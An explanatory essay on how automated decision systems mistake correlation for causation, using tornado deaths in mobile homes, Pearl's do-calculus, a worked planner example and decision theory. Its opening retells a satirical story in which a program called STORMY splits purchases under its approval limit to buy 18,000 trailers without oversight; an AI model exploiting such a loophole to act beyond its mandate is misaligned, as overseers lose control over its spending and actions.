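# How automated decisions come to act on a location instead of the cause of a risk

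## A weather computer in a story, and the difference between predicting and intervening

Automated decision systems are programs that score cases or options to make a decision or strongly influence one. Hospitals, police forces and insurers use them. These programs often learn from records of past harm, which usually include a location, such as an address, a postcode or a stretch of road. If harm clusters in certain places, a program can learn that pattern and act on the places, even though something else causes the harm. People made this error before such software existed, and most of the terms for describing it come from statistics.

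### The story of STORMY

Jeff Duntemann wrote the flash fiction story "STORMY Vs. the Tornadoes" in 1990 for his magazine *PC Techniques*. When he reposted it in May 2023, he described it in *STORMY Vs. the AI Doom Kvetchers* (Duntemann, 2023) as a humor piece and a satire on people's idea of AI in 1990.

STORMY is a program at the US Weather Service, which has received 25 million dollars for a system that can halve annual American tornado deaths. Its programmers spend a year feeding it every statistic, news item and paper on tornadoes. They also let it plan its own project and place orders under 2,000 dollars without further approval. Over six months it buys 18,000 derelict house trailers for 21 million dollars, or about 1,170 dollars each, which is under the limit. The trailers go to an abandoned military base in western Nebraska, where they form a pyramid nine layers high.

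An angry senator travels to see the pyramid with Anthony Petter, the programmer responsible. Petter types in the senator's question, asking what made the program think that stacking old trailers in the middle of nowhere would save lives. STORMY replies that tornadoes "always seem to strike places where there are lots of mobile homes". The senator concludes that the program noticed tornadoes wreck trailers and moved 18,000 of them out of harm's way, but missed the fact that nobody lived in them. Then funnel clouds appear on every side, travelling against the wind. Petter finally asks for what purpose STORMY bought the trailers, and it answers "bait".

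The two readings differ on what STORMY gets wrong. In the senator's reading, STORMY has the wrong goal. It protects trailers as a proxy for the people who usually live in them. A proxy is a variable used in place of the one that matters because it is easier to measure or act on. Trailers are easy to count and move, but an empty trailer no longer represents anyone. In the reading suggested by the last line, STORMY has the right goal, fewer deaths, but a mistaken theory of the weather. It assumes that trailers attract tornadoes, so a large enough heap of them in an empty place will draw tornadoes away from towns.

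STORMY's remark about mobile homes fits either reading equally well. STORMY observes that two things occur together, and that observation could be used to justify a plan to rescue trailers or to sacrifice them.

In the story, the bait works. The tornadoes converge on the pyramid, the two men survive in the drainpipes of a culvert, and years pass before anyone in the country sees another tornado. Duntemann had to suspend the physics of storms to get this ending, and a satire is not evidence about weather or machines. In real weather, the theory is false. *The Online Tornado FAQ*, from the government's Storm Prediction Center, calls mobile home parks "reliable indicators, not attractors" of tornadoes. An indicator is enough to guess where tornadoes have struck, but STORMY's plan requires something that attracts them.

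### Seeing and doing

Two things are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance, whatever the reason. An indicator only needs to be correlated with what it predicts. An intervention sets the value of a variable, whereas an observer only records the value it already has.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has built a theory of causation around this contrast. In his lecture slides, Pearl (2022) labels association "seeing" and intervention "doing", and gives each a question: what if I see this, and what if I do it? His examples for doing are whether a headache will go away if I take aspirin, and what would happen if we banned cigarettes.

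His notation keeps the two apart:

- P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X happens to have the value x.
- P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x.

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) describes the expression with "do" as holding X constant at x "by deliberate action". *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) explains that the plain expression describes only the individuals whose X is already x, while the expression with "do" describes the whole population as it would be if someone fixed X at x for everybody. Looking only at the cases where X = x changes nothing in the world, but intervening changes the system, and other variables may change as a result.

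For STORMY, let X be the number of mobile homes at a place and Y a tornado strike there. One can estimate P(strike | X = many) from existing records by counting how many of the places with many mobile homes were struck. One finds P(strike | do(X = many)) by moving mobile homes to places that had none and waiting to see whether tornadoes strike. STORMY is the first in the story to try this.

A causal effect is the difference that an intervention makes to an outcome. For an outcome that either happens or does not, and an action that one either takes or does not, Pearl and his co-authors write the average causal effect as

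P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

If trailers do not attract tornadoes, this difference is zero for trailers and tornado strikes, however strongly the two are correlated in the records.

The textbook's example is ice cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because both are more common in hot weather. Temperature is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The causal diagram has an arrow from temperature to ice cream sales and another from temperature to crime, but none between sales and crime. Suppose a mayor shuts every ice cream shop. Sales no longer depend on temperature, so we delete the arrow from temperature to sales, a step that Pearl and colleagues call surgery on the graph. The remaining graph has no path from sales to crime, so closing the shops doesn't change the crime rate. A police chief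 who only wanted to predict whether the evening would be busy could still have found the sales figures useful, as long as nobody interfered with the shops.

STORMY's theory gives a different diagram:

trailers at a place → tornadoes at that place → deaths at that place ← people living there

The last arrow is there because a tornado over an empty plain kills nobody. STORMY picks a place without people and sets the number of trailers there to 18,000. This removes the arrows into "trailers", such as the one from cheap land, which normally determines where a trailer park goes. The arrows out of "trailers" remain, so the tornadoes move with the trailers to Nebraska, where they kill nobody.

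The plan also requires that trailers in Nebraska reduce tornadoes everywhere else, a causal link that is easy to overlook. Without it, the pyramid would only attract extra tornadoes, and the towns would be no safer. Even if trailers did attract storms, a correlation across places between mobile homes and tornado strikes could not show whether putting trailers in one place reduces tornadoes elsewhere. In Duntemann's ending, the trailers both draw tornadoes to Nebraska and reduce them elsewhere.

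The diagram for real weather replaces the arrow from trailers to tornadoes with one from living in a mobile home to dying in a tornado, because mobile homes break up more easily than well-built houses. Buying up empty trailers then does not prevent deaths. The senator's version works without trailers attracting tornadoes, as long as the program counts wrecked trailers when it should count deaths.

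### What the records cannot settle

Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics*, a survey article, that a program cannot find out which diagram is right from observational data alone, however much it has. At best, such data give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. A doctor cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease, because the laws of probability do not determine how a distribution changes when someone changes the conditions. On Pearl's account, every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test.

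A larger sample doesn't correct a wrong assumption of this kind either. Enough data will usually outweigh a statistician's poor initial guess about the size of some quantity, but a mistaken belief about what causes what keeps its influence however many records come in. So STORMY could not have learned what trailers do to tornadoes from the statistics in its year of training. It might have learned this from the papers, since some of them presumably reported what meteorologists already knew about the causes of storms, which is a different kind of input from a table of strikes.

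The same limit applies to defining a confounder, because telling a confounder from a variable on the route from X to Y requires knowing or assuming which way the arrows point. Pearl rejects the definition of a confounder as anything that correlates with both X and Y. A program could check that mechanically, but a variable on the route would also pass the test. Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure then correlates with both taking the drug and having a stroke, but it is the means by which the drug works. An analyst who compared only patients with equal blood pressure after treatment would hide the benefit the study was looking for.

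With the arrows in place, ordinary records can go a long way. If Z is the only confounder of X and Y, and the records include it, the adjustment formula gives the effect of an intervention from observations alone:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

The formula averages the outcome across the levels of the confounder, weighting each level by how common it is in the whole population. Pearl and his co-authors work through a drug study with 700 patients. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it. Among women, 73% recovered with it and 69% without it. Weighted by the shares of men and women in the study, recovery is 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does, an effect of about five percentage points. The pooled figures, which ignore sex, make the drug look harmful because women, who recovered less often with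 or without the drug, were more likely to take it. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and the formula resolves it only for someone who already accepts that sex influences both drug-taking and recovery.

A randomized experiment needs much less of this. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, no arrow runs into "drug", and the expressions with and without "do" have the same value. But such experiments are impossible for many questions about places. In the textbook's wildfire example, nobody can randomize the weather because nobody can control it.

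Some statisticians doubt that any of this requires new mathematics. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (Lattimore and Rohde, 2019) shows that standard Bayesian statistics is enough to estimate causal effects, as long as the model specifies what an intervention changes and what it leaves alone. The disagreement is about where to write that assumption down. In either notation, someone has to specify whether trailers attract tornadoes.

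### Four ways a place and a harm can go together

An address used as a variable combines the ground, the buildings, the people inside them and the habits of whoever keeps the records. A correlation between a place and a harm can therefore arise in at least four ways, and the result of acting on the place depends on which of them produced the correlation.

1. The place causes the harm. A road bends sharply behind a high hedge, and drivers crash there. If the council straightens the bend, those crashes stop.

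2. The place and the harm have a common cause. People die in hospitals far more often than in hotels, because serious illness brings people to hospital and also kills them. Illness is the confounder, and moving the patients to a hotel would not save them.

3. The place contains the cause. Cooking burns happen in the kitchen because the stove is there. If the family moves the stove to another room, the burns will move with it. Locking the kitchen helps only for as long as nobody cooks anywhere else.

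4. Someone records the harm more often there. A street with a speed camera yields more speeding fines than a street without one, even if drivers go equally fast on both. This is reporting bias, a distortion in records that arises because people or instruments note events more often in some places than in others. Removing the camera would bring the count down without slowing a single car.

In all four cases, P(harm | place) is high. A program that ranks places by past harm would put the bend, the hospital, the kitchen and the street with the camera near the top of their lists, and the ranking would accurately describe the records. The difference between the cases appears only when someone acts.

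The Storm Prediction Center notes that a brief, weak tornado might go unnoticed in the wilderness, or damage sturdy houses so lightly that observers mistake it for ordinary storm wind, but the same tornado can blow a mobile home apart. Some of tornadoes' apparent attraction to mobile home parks is therefore reporting bias. The fragile homes are also a cause of deaths in the parks. Both facts would strengthen the pattern that STORMY cites, but neither supports the bait plan.

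Acting on a place can mean rebuilding it, closing it, watching it more closely or moving people out of it, and each of these is a different intervention with its own effect. Pearl and colleagues' method assumes that an intervention has no side effects, meaning that setting X does not directly disturb anything else further down the line. Their example of a side effect is a patient who must take a drug against his religious objections, and who may recover differently from one who simply received it. Where side effects exist, the model has to include them explicitly. They are hard to avoid when the intervention is on a place. A family that leaves a trailer park gets away from a weak building, but it may also lose its neighbors, a short drive to work and a rent it could afford, none of which appears in a model whose only variable is the address.

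## Why tornado deaths cluster where they do

In American records, tornado deaths do cluster where mobile homes are common. To find out why, one can split the deaths at a place into factors. The hazard is the damaging event, here the tornado. Exposure is the people in its way, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them if it reaches them. As a rough product:

deaths per year = tornadoes per year × people in the path of each × chance of death for a person in the path

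A place with few tornadoes can still have many deaths if either of the other factors is large. Reporting bias makes it harder to count tornadoes accurately.

### Tornadoes peak in the Plains, deaths in the South

Ashley (2007), in *Spatial and Temporal Analysis of Tornado Fatalities in the United States*, mapped nearly 19,000 deaths from 1880 to 2005 onto a grid of squares 60 kilometers wide. Tornadoes are most frequent in Tornado Alley, a belt of the Great Plains, but deaths peak farther southeast, in the valleys of the lower Arkansas, Tennessee and lower Mississippi rivers. Over that period, Mississippi had 13.8 tornado deaths per 1,000 square kilometers, compared with 3.3 in Kansas and 1.4 in Nebraska.

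Tornadoes in the Southeast are no stronger on average than those in the Plains, but they kill about twice as many people each. E&E News analyzed tornadoes from 1950 to 2019 in an article that Scientific American reprinted as *Migrating Tornadoes Bring Heightened Danger to the Southeast*. The analysis excluded the weakest class on the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and estimates wind speed from damage. The average rating was 1.59 in the Southeast and 1.6 in the Plains, while the average number of deaths per tornado was 0.24 in the Southeast and 0.12 in the Plains. The Southeast also has about 1.6 times as many people per square mile. Having more people in a tornado's path could therefore explain a good part of the difference in deaths, although a single density figure for each region is only a rough guide to 70 years.

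Tornado activity is shifting east. E&E News counted 42% more tornadoes in the Southeast in the second half of the period than in the first, and 20% fewer in the Plains. A study by Victor Gensini and Harold Brooks, summarized by PreventionWeb, also found an eastward shift, but Tornado Alley still had the most tornadoes.

The locations in tornado death records are approximate. Ashley placed each death in the town named in the report, or at the county seat if the report named only a county. This matters little on a 60-kilometer grid, but a program that used the same file to rank towns would count deaths in county seats that the tornado had missed. Officials also probably left many African Americans out of the early southern counts, so the true southern peak may be higher than the recorded one.

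Only 28.6% of the descriptions of tornado deaths from 1950 to 1984 have enough detail to show what kind of building the victims were in, compared with 95.6% from 1985 to 2005, so Ashley used the later years. In that period, 44% of the deaths were in mobile homes, which then made up between 7% and 8% of American housing. In Arkansas, Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi and Tennessee combined, 52% of the deaths were in mobile homes.

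### Nine candidate reasons

Ashley listed nine possible reasons for the southern peak. He had data on some of them and could only suggest the others.

| Candidate reason | What Ashley could check |
|---|---|
| Many strong tornadoes, despite fewer tornadoes overall | Maps of tornadoes by strength |
| More tornadoes at night | Night-time shares of tornadoes and of deaths |
| Faster-moving storms in the cool season, which leave less time to react | Nothing directly |
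| Many mobile homes and weakly framed houses | County housing data, and the building in which people died |
| Forest that hides an approaching tornado | A map of tree cover |
| Haze and low cloud | Nothing directly |
| Higher population density | Population data |
| No distinct tornado season, which may breed complacency | The calendar of tornadoes, but not people's attitudes |
| Education, ways of coping, warning systems | A map of poverty, but none of the three directly |

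The evidence on darkness is the clearest. From 1985 to 2005, 25.8% of tornadoes but 42.5% of tornado deaths occurred between sunset and sunrise, a statistically significant difference. On average, a night tornado killed about twice as many people as a daytime one. Spotters cannot see a tornado in the dark, and sleeping people miss warnings. Mobile-home residents are also more likely to be at home at night, so part of the effect of darkness is an effect of housing, and adding the two effects would count that part twice.

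Forests do not easily explain why tornado deaths are high in the Mississippi Delta, a flat and largely treeless flood plain. Ashley suggests that open country may reduce deaths on the Plains more than trees increase them in the South.

The maps fit the housing explanation well. Mobile homes make up well over 20% of the housing in most southeastern counties. But poverty, forest and nighttime tornadoes are also common there. Any of these could be a confounder, and comparing maps cannot separate their effects from the effect of housing.

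Death rates per resident are more informative. The National Severe Storms Laboratory, a federal research center, counted 191 deaths in mobile homes and 130 in other residences from 1985 to 1995. Only 6.1% of Americans lived in mobile homes, so their death rate was 22.6 times that of everyone else. Mobile homes may be more common where tornadoes strike most, so the laboratory repeated the calculation assuming that 12.2% of people in tornado country, twice the national share, lived in them. Their death rate was still 10.6 times that of other residents. By the same arithmetic, the two rates would be equal only if about 60% of the people in tornadoes' way lived in mobile homes, so exposure cannot plausibly explain the gap. The calculation doesn't show whether the danger comes from the building or from something about its residents, such as age or disability.

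### Alabama and Kansas

Alabama and Kansas have similar tornado hazards. Kansas has more tornadoes a year, but those in Alabama damage a larger total area. *Finescale Assessment of Mobile Home Tornado Vulnerability* (Strader and Ashley, 2018) compared how often tornadoes in the two states would hit mobile homes.

They took the locations of the homes from property records and searched aerial photographs for the many homes missing from those records. They then simulated 10,000 years of tornadoes rated EF1 or higher. The program drew each tornado's length, width, direction and strength at random from the historical record and placed more tornadoes where past ones had been more frequent. They counted any home in a simulated path as hit.

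A simulated tornado hit a mobile home with probability 0.18 in Alabama and 0.04 in Kansas. Strader and Ashley attribute the difference to Alabama having more mobile homes, about 203,000 against 57,000, and to those homes being more scattered. Nearly 80% of Alabama's mobile homes are on rural or thinly built land, while about two thirds of those in Kansas are in towns and suburbs, often in parks, because farmland and zoning keep Kansas towns compact. A tornado on a random path is more likely to hit at least one home when homes are scattered than when they are clustered. The probability of hitting more than 100 mobile homes was almost the same in both states, 0.0098 in Alabama and 0.0087 in Kansas, because a tornado that hits a Kansas park hits many homes together.

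In the simulation, tornadoes hit an average of 68 mobile homes a year in Alabama and 14 in Kansas. The yearly chance of any one home being hit differs much less, at about 1 in 3,000 in Alabama and 1 in 4,100 in Kansas. Most of the gap in totals exists because Alabama has more mobile homes. If the hazard were even across the state, spreading the same homes more widely would not change the average number hit, but the hits would come more steadily, with fewer large disasters.

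The simulation counts homes hit, not deaths. Strader and Ashley compared deaths in two groups of four states from 1985 to 2017. Tornadoes killed 867 people in Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi and Tennessee, 355 of them in mobile homes. They killed 351 people in Kansas, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Texas, 109 of them in mobile homes. Mobile homes cannot fully explain the southern peak, because the southern group had about twice as many deaths outside them, 512 against 242. The outbreak of 27 April 2011, which killed many people in permanent houses, accounts for part of that difference.

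### What gave way near Beauregard

On the afternoon of 3 March 2019, a tornado with winds of about 170 miles per hour killed 23 people in Lee County, Alabama, as it moved from near Beauregard toward Smiths Station. Strader, Roueche and Davis studied the event, from the first forecasts to the wreckage, in *Unpacking Tornado Disasters*.

Forecasters had flagged the region two days earlier. The tornado warning came about nine minutes before the tornado reached the area where most of the victims lived, less than the national average of about 15. Strader and colleagues still judged the forecasts accurate and timely, and looked for the main cause of the deaths in the buildings.

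Nineteen of the 23 died in manufactured homes, the official term for factory-built homes made under the federal building code that took effect in 1976. Older factory-built homes are officially called mobile homes, though most researchers use "mobile home" for both. For every 100 manufactured homes with visible damage, 12 people died, about five times the rate in permanent houses.

Engineers went door to door and found that the homes' anchorage had almost always failed first. A tornado pushes a building sideways and also lifts it. Many of the newer homes stood on pan systems, which use diagonal struts to transfer the sideways force to a metal pan on the ground but rely on the home's weight alone to resist the lift. Others had straps and ground anchors, which were often corroded. When the anchorage gave way, the home slid, rolled or left the ground, and broke up around its occupants. Some homes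 broke apart before the tornado's strongest winds reached them.

The other four victims were in two permanent houses that stood on masonry walls with nothing fastening them down. These houses failed much as the manufactured homes did, while permanent houses bolted to concrete slabs always kept at least some walls standing. So a home's attachment to the ground seems to matter more than whether it was built in a factory. A program that had only "mobile home" in its data would be using a proxy for weak attachment to the ground, which would work in most cases but be wrong for those two houses.

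These findings come from one tornado, and emergency crews had moved some of the debris before the engineers could see how each home was anchored. Davis (2020) notes in a master's thesis on anchorage, *Analysis of Manufactured Home Vulnerability in Extreme Winds*, that researchers had not fully explored the physical processes behind the higher death rates.

### The dispute over newer homes

An Associated Press analysis, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Homes that become deadly*, found that tornadoes had killed 815 people in mobile or manufactured homes since 1996. These deaths were 53% of all tornado deaths at home, although mobile and manufactured homes make up less than 6% of American housing units. In tornadoes with winds of 135 miles per hour or less, their share of deaths at home was 79%.

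Lesli Gooch, chief executive of the Manufactured Housing Institute, the industry's trade body, replied that such figures combine homes of all ages. She argued that changes to the federal codes in 1976, 1994 and 2008 made a big difference, and that new homes were being blamed for the faults of the oldest. This is a fair criticism of the total, since a pooled count cannot show how the newest homes perform. Industry representatives had already made this argument to the National Weather Service in Oklahoma in 1994, and the National Severe Storms Laboratory answered that any reduction in deaths had yet to appear.

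Stephen Strader, who worked on the Beauregard study, answered Gooch with its results. All 19 people killed in manufactured homes were in homes built after 1983, and 15 were in homes built after 1994. These counts do not give a death rate for newer homes, because they do not include how many homes of each age the tornado hit. But the average damaged manufactured home there dated from 1994, which suggests that the newer ones did no better. One possible reason is that the 1994 rule changes toughened the standards for hurricane coasts but left those for the rest of the country, known as Wind Zone I, largely as they were. Almost all of Alabama lies in Zone I.

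Harold Brooks, of the National Severe Storms Laboratory, argued that if newer mobile homes were safer, the share of at-home deaths that occur in mobile homes would be falling, and it isn't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because improvements in permanent houses would keep the share up even if mobile homes had become safer too.

State figures are also inconclusive. In Associated Press counts republished in Western Kansas News' *More than half of at-home tornado deaths occur in mobile homes* (2026), 58 of Florida's 67 at-home deaths were in mobile homes, the highest share among the ten states with the most tornado deaths. Yet the stricter hurricane standards apply throughout Florida. Many of those homes may predate the standards, but the counts do not separate homes by age.

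### Do trailer parks attract tornadoes?

The belief that trailer parks attract tornadoes concerns only where tornadoes occur. Alabama has more than five times as many mobile homes per square kilometer as Kansas but fewer tornadoes, the opposite of what the belief would predict. But the two states differ in climate, so this comparison cannot rule out a local effect. Tornado records do show more tornadoes near people, mainly because people report them.

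Corey Potvin and colleagues estimated the size of this reporting bias in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019). Their statistical model of the central United States from 1975 to 2016 treats the number of reports at a place as the number of tornadoes multiplied by the chance that someone reports one, both of which are unknown. By their estimate, only about 45% of the tornadoes in the area were recorded. The share was above 90% within 5 kilometers of a city of more than 100,000 people and below 70% at 20 to 25 kilometers. Population density explained more of the variation in reports than distance from a city, terrain roughness or road density did.

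Trailer parks at the edge of a city would correlate with recorded tornadoes even if tornadoes struck the area around the city and remote country equally often.

Strength ratings have a similar bias. *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (2022) explains that observers underrate many tornadoes because there is too little in their path to damage. A tornado that crosses bare fields may get a lower rating than an identical one that wrecks a row of trailers.

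The excess of tornado reports near towns has shrunk over the decades. By 2002–2011, the difference in report density between town and country in the central Plains was no longer statistically significant, perhaps partly because there were more storm chasers. But many tornadoes still go unreported, so a program trained on the whole record since 1950 would learn both weather patterns and changes in how people observed tornadoes.

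A study by Olivia Kellner and Dev Niyogi of where tornadoes touched down in Indiana from 1950 to 2012 suggests that the land near towns may affect tornadoes. Purdue University's *Landscape 'transition zones' may influence where tornadoes strike* (2014) reports that 61% of the touchdowns were within a kilometer of urban land and 43% within a kilometer of forest, with some close to both. Kellner and Niyogi propose that an abrupt change in the height of surface features, as at the edge of a town or a wood, can stretch or squash a column of air and make it spin faster.

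The 61% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of Indiana lies within a kilometer of urban land. If that share were also 61%, touchdowns would be no more common there than elsewhere. Touchdowns also correlated moderately to strongly with population density, but both the mechanism and reporting bias would produce that correlation. The researchers note that towns generate more reports, but they also point to the many touchdowns in thinly populated areas where the landscape changes sharply. They present the effect only as a possibility.

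Even if they are right, the cause would be the change in the landscape. A trailer park at the edge of a town would be located where that change occurs, but moving the trailers would not remove it. To test whether trailers have an effect, researchers would have to compare places with the same population and similar terrain but different numbers of mobile homes, after correcting for missed reports. They could also compare places before and after a trailer park opened. The Indiana study made neither comparison.

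### What each action would change

Moving empty trailers, as the computer in the STORMY story did, changes none of the factors, but moving occupied ones changes how often a tornado hits them. By Strader and Ashley's figures, a household that moved its home from Alabama to Kansas would cut its yearly chance of a hit by roughly a quarter, though the home would be as weak as before. Rehousing the same family in a well-anchored building nearby would make a far larger difference by reducing the family's vulnerability.

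Over the 33 years to 2017, tornadoes killed about 10 people a year in the four Plains states and about 26 a year in the four southern ones. A program that spread a fixed budget for anchors or shelters according to tornado frequency would concentrate on the Plains, directing much of the money away from the states where more people die. Choosing where to spend determines who receives help, but doesn't by itself change any factor behind the deaths.

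Anchoring a home lowers its occupants' chance of dying if a tornado hits it. Strader and colleagues suggest extending the hurricane-zone standards to tornado-prone regions, citing studies in which homes built to those standards did better in extreme winds. But the standards assume straight-line wind, while tornadoes also lift, and neither manufactured nor ordinary permanent homes can withstand the most violent tornadoes. Such tornadoes caused about two thirds of the deaths from 1950 to 2004, according to Ashley. However, the Associated Press counted more than 240 deaths in mobile homes in tornadoes with winds of 135 miles per hour or less, in which stronger anchoring is more likely to hold.

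Cost is also an obstacle. In the survey *Exploring southeast US mobile and manufactured home residents’ anchoring decisions* (2022), residents named it more often than any other barrier to strengthening their homes. Those whose homes had no anchorage might be willing to spend $500 to $999 on protective measures in general. Most participants knew nothing about their home's wind resistance, and only half knew the term "tie-down".

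A shelter protects people during a tornado without strengthening their homes. One shelter can serve a whole mobile home park, which suits Kansas, although a 1991 bill to require underground shelters at parks there failed. In Alabama the homes are scattered. Strader says many southeastern mobile homes are 20 minutes from a city, and families near Beauregard had about nine minutes to reach safety. Opening churches and other sturdy buildings near people's homes can shorten the trip. In 2023, according to the Associated Press, a tornado crossed two neighboring Alabama counties. Autauga County had about half an hour's warning but no safer places to send people, and seven died in mobile homes. Elmore County sounded its sirens, made 16,772 phone calls and opened 16 churches and other buildings. Homes were destroyed there too, but nobody died. The contrast is consistent with shelters saving lives,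 though two counties are a small sample and the tornado may not have been equally strong in both.

Better night-time warnings would address the higher death toll after dark by waking people who would otherwise sleep through the danger. But warnings don't make buildings any stronger, so they save lives only if people respond and have somewhere to go. For a family in an unanchored home, that means reaching a sturdier building in time. False alarms make people less likely to respond, and about 75% of the tornado warnings issued in the United States from 2007 to 2012 were false. Strader and colleagues note that most residents of mobile homes in the Southeast stay inside them during a tornado.

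## How a planner turns a correlation into an action

The planner in an automated decision system predicts the result of each action on a list and picks the one with the best prediction. To choose among anchoring homes, opening shelters and moving people, it needs a separate prediction for each, because each changes a different factor in tornado deaths. If those predictions come from a model that has learned only which things occur together, the planner can calculate correctly and still choose a useless action.

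### From records to a choice

A simple planner works in five steps.

1. Someone collects records. Each row describes one county in one year: how many trailers it had, whether a tornado struck and how many people died.
2. A learning program fits a predictor to the rows. The predictor takes the features of a county and returns the chance of a strike.
3. The designers, or the program itself, draw up a list of actions, such as hauling trailers away, anchoring homes or doing nothing.
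4. For each action, the planner edits the county's row to show how it would look afterwards, and runs the predictor on the edited row.
5. The planner picks the action with the best predicted result, or the best result per dollar.

The error occurs at step 4. The predictor estimates P(strike | X = few), the frequency of strikes among counties that already had few trailers. The planner applies that figure to a county where somebody has just removed the trailers, but it needs P(strike | do(X = few)) there. The software runs normally because the edited row looks like any other row and both probabilities are between 0 and 1.

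Designers usually test a predictor on rows they held back from the fitting. This test cannot detect the error, because the held-back rows also come from counties where nobody intervened. A predictor can score very well on the test and still predict the wrong outcome for every action on the list.

### A thousand invented counties

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 500 counties are stormy and 500 are calm. Trailers are common in 80% of the stormy counties and 20% of the calm ones. Each year, a tornado strikes 30% of stormy counties and 5% of calm ones, whether or not trailers are common there.

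| Counties | Number | Struck in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stormy, many trailers | 400 | 120 |
| Calm, many trailers | 100 | 5 |
| Stormy, few trailers | 100 | 30 |
| Calm, few trailers | 400 | 20 |

Tornadoes strike 25% of the counties with many trailers (125 of 500) and 10% of those with few (50 of 500). A predictor given only the trailer numbers will learn these two percentages, and they are correct as predictions.

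A strike kills an average of four people where the occupied homes are unanchored and one where they are anchored. At the start, no homes are anchored. Each trailer county has enough empty trailers that hauling them away would move it into the "few trailers" class. The planner's predictions and the true results for such a county are as follows.

| Action | Deaths a year, as predicted from P(strike \| X) | Deaths a year, in fact |
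|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Haul away empty trailers | 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 | 0.25 × 4 = 1.00 |
| Anchor the homes | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

If both actions cost the same, the planner still chooses anchoring, because the false benefit of hauling is smaller than the real benefit of anchoring. Suppose instead that hauling costs 1 million dollars per county and anchoring costs 2 million. With 2 million dollars to spend, the planner expects to save 0.75 lives a year by anchoring homes in one county, or 1.20 by hauling trailers out of two. It hauls the trailers and saves nobody. The planner can therefore choose an action with a smaller, false benefit if that action is cheap enough, as hauling derelict trailers is.

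### Back-door adjustment and where it fails

The adjustment formula that resolved the drug study also works here. It weights each level of the confounder Z by its share of the population, P(Z = z). Statisticians call this back-door adjustment because it blocks the path that leads backwards from trailers to storminess and from there to strikes.

Pearl's condition for using the adjustment formula is that no variable in Z may be downstream of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Storminess meets both requirements. With many trailers everywhere, strikes would occur in 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% of counties. The sum is the same with few trailers everywhere, so trailers have no effect on strikes.

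The 17.5% is an average over all counties. The counties that now have many trailers should be weighted by their own mix, 80% stormy and 20% calm, which gives 25% with or without the trailers. Hauling the trailers away therefore leaves expected deaths there at 1.00.

The formula fails if the records omit the confounder. Without data on storminess, the other columns reveal very little about the effect of trailers. If every county had many trailers, the half that already do would contribute 12.5 percentage points to the overall strike rate. The other half has never been observed with many trailers, so it could add anything from 0 to 50 points, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5%. By the same reasoning, the rate if every county had few trailers could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. These ranges are consistent with trailers attracting tornadoes, repelling them or having no effect.

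A badly measured confounder is nearly as troublesome as an omitted one. Suppose the records mislabel one county in five, stormy as calm or calm as stormy, regardless of its housing. After adjusting for the label, the analyst estimates that strikes occur in 23% of counties with many trailers and 12% of those with few. The adjustment shrinks the false effect only from 15 percentage points to 11.

Some combinations may never occur in the records. If every county with trailers were stormy, no row would show what happens in a calm county with trailers, and that term of the sum could not be calculated. A program can fill the gap by extending a trend, but the result is a guess. No county on record contained a pyramid of 18,000 trailers, so the records had no data on what STORMY's plan would do.

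The formula works only if the causal diagram is right and the planned action resembles the variation in the data. Counties that never had many trailers may differ from counties where a government removed them, for example because of the housing the former owners moved into.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have long argued over the choice between these two probabilities. Evidential and causal decision theory both tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules like this:

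- Evidential: choose the act a with the highest E(U | A = a).
- Causal: choose the act a with the highest E(U(a)).

E stands for the average and U for utility. U(a) is the utility an agent would have if an outside intervention set the act to a, so the second expression is the one Pearl writes with "do".

The smoking lesion is the standard case for telling evidential and causal agents apart. In this imaginary world, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In the usual version, smoking itself is harmless and the agent would enjoy it. The evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it will get cancer. The causal agent smokes because refraining wouldn't remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reach these results in *Functional Decision Theory*. Sjölander points out that a statistician would recognize the case as ordinary confounding.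 The lesion corresponds to storminess, smoking to trailers, and cancer to tornadoes.

The link to the back-door formula is close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a version by Brian Skyrms, who separates the factors an agent cannot influence, K, from those it may influence, C:

expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A)]

The outer sum runs over K and the inner one over C. The weights P(K) stay the same whatever the agent does, as do the weights P(Z = z) in the adjustment formula. If K is storminess and C is tornado strikes, an official using this rule would see no advantage in having few trailers. An official applying the evidential rule to the county frequencies would reject harmless cheap housing because counties with more trailers have more tornadoes.

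Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that a thoughtful agent would not make this mistake. Suppose the lesion leads to smoking only by producing an urge to smoke, which the agent can feel. Philosophers call this urge a "tickle". Once the agent notices it, smoking gives no further evidence about the lesion. Cancer is then equally probable whether the agent smokes or not, so the evidential agent smokes too. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells generalized this defense by replacing the urge with the agent's own beliefs and desires.

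The defense requires considerable self-knowledge. David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose by them, and that a theory of rational choice should give these agents good advice too. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know what she wants and still not know how her wants produce her choice. Eells answered with a version in which the agent keeps updating her beliefs as she deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that this version does not cover every case, and that even where evidential theory then gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason.

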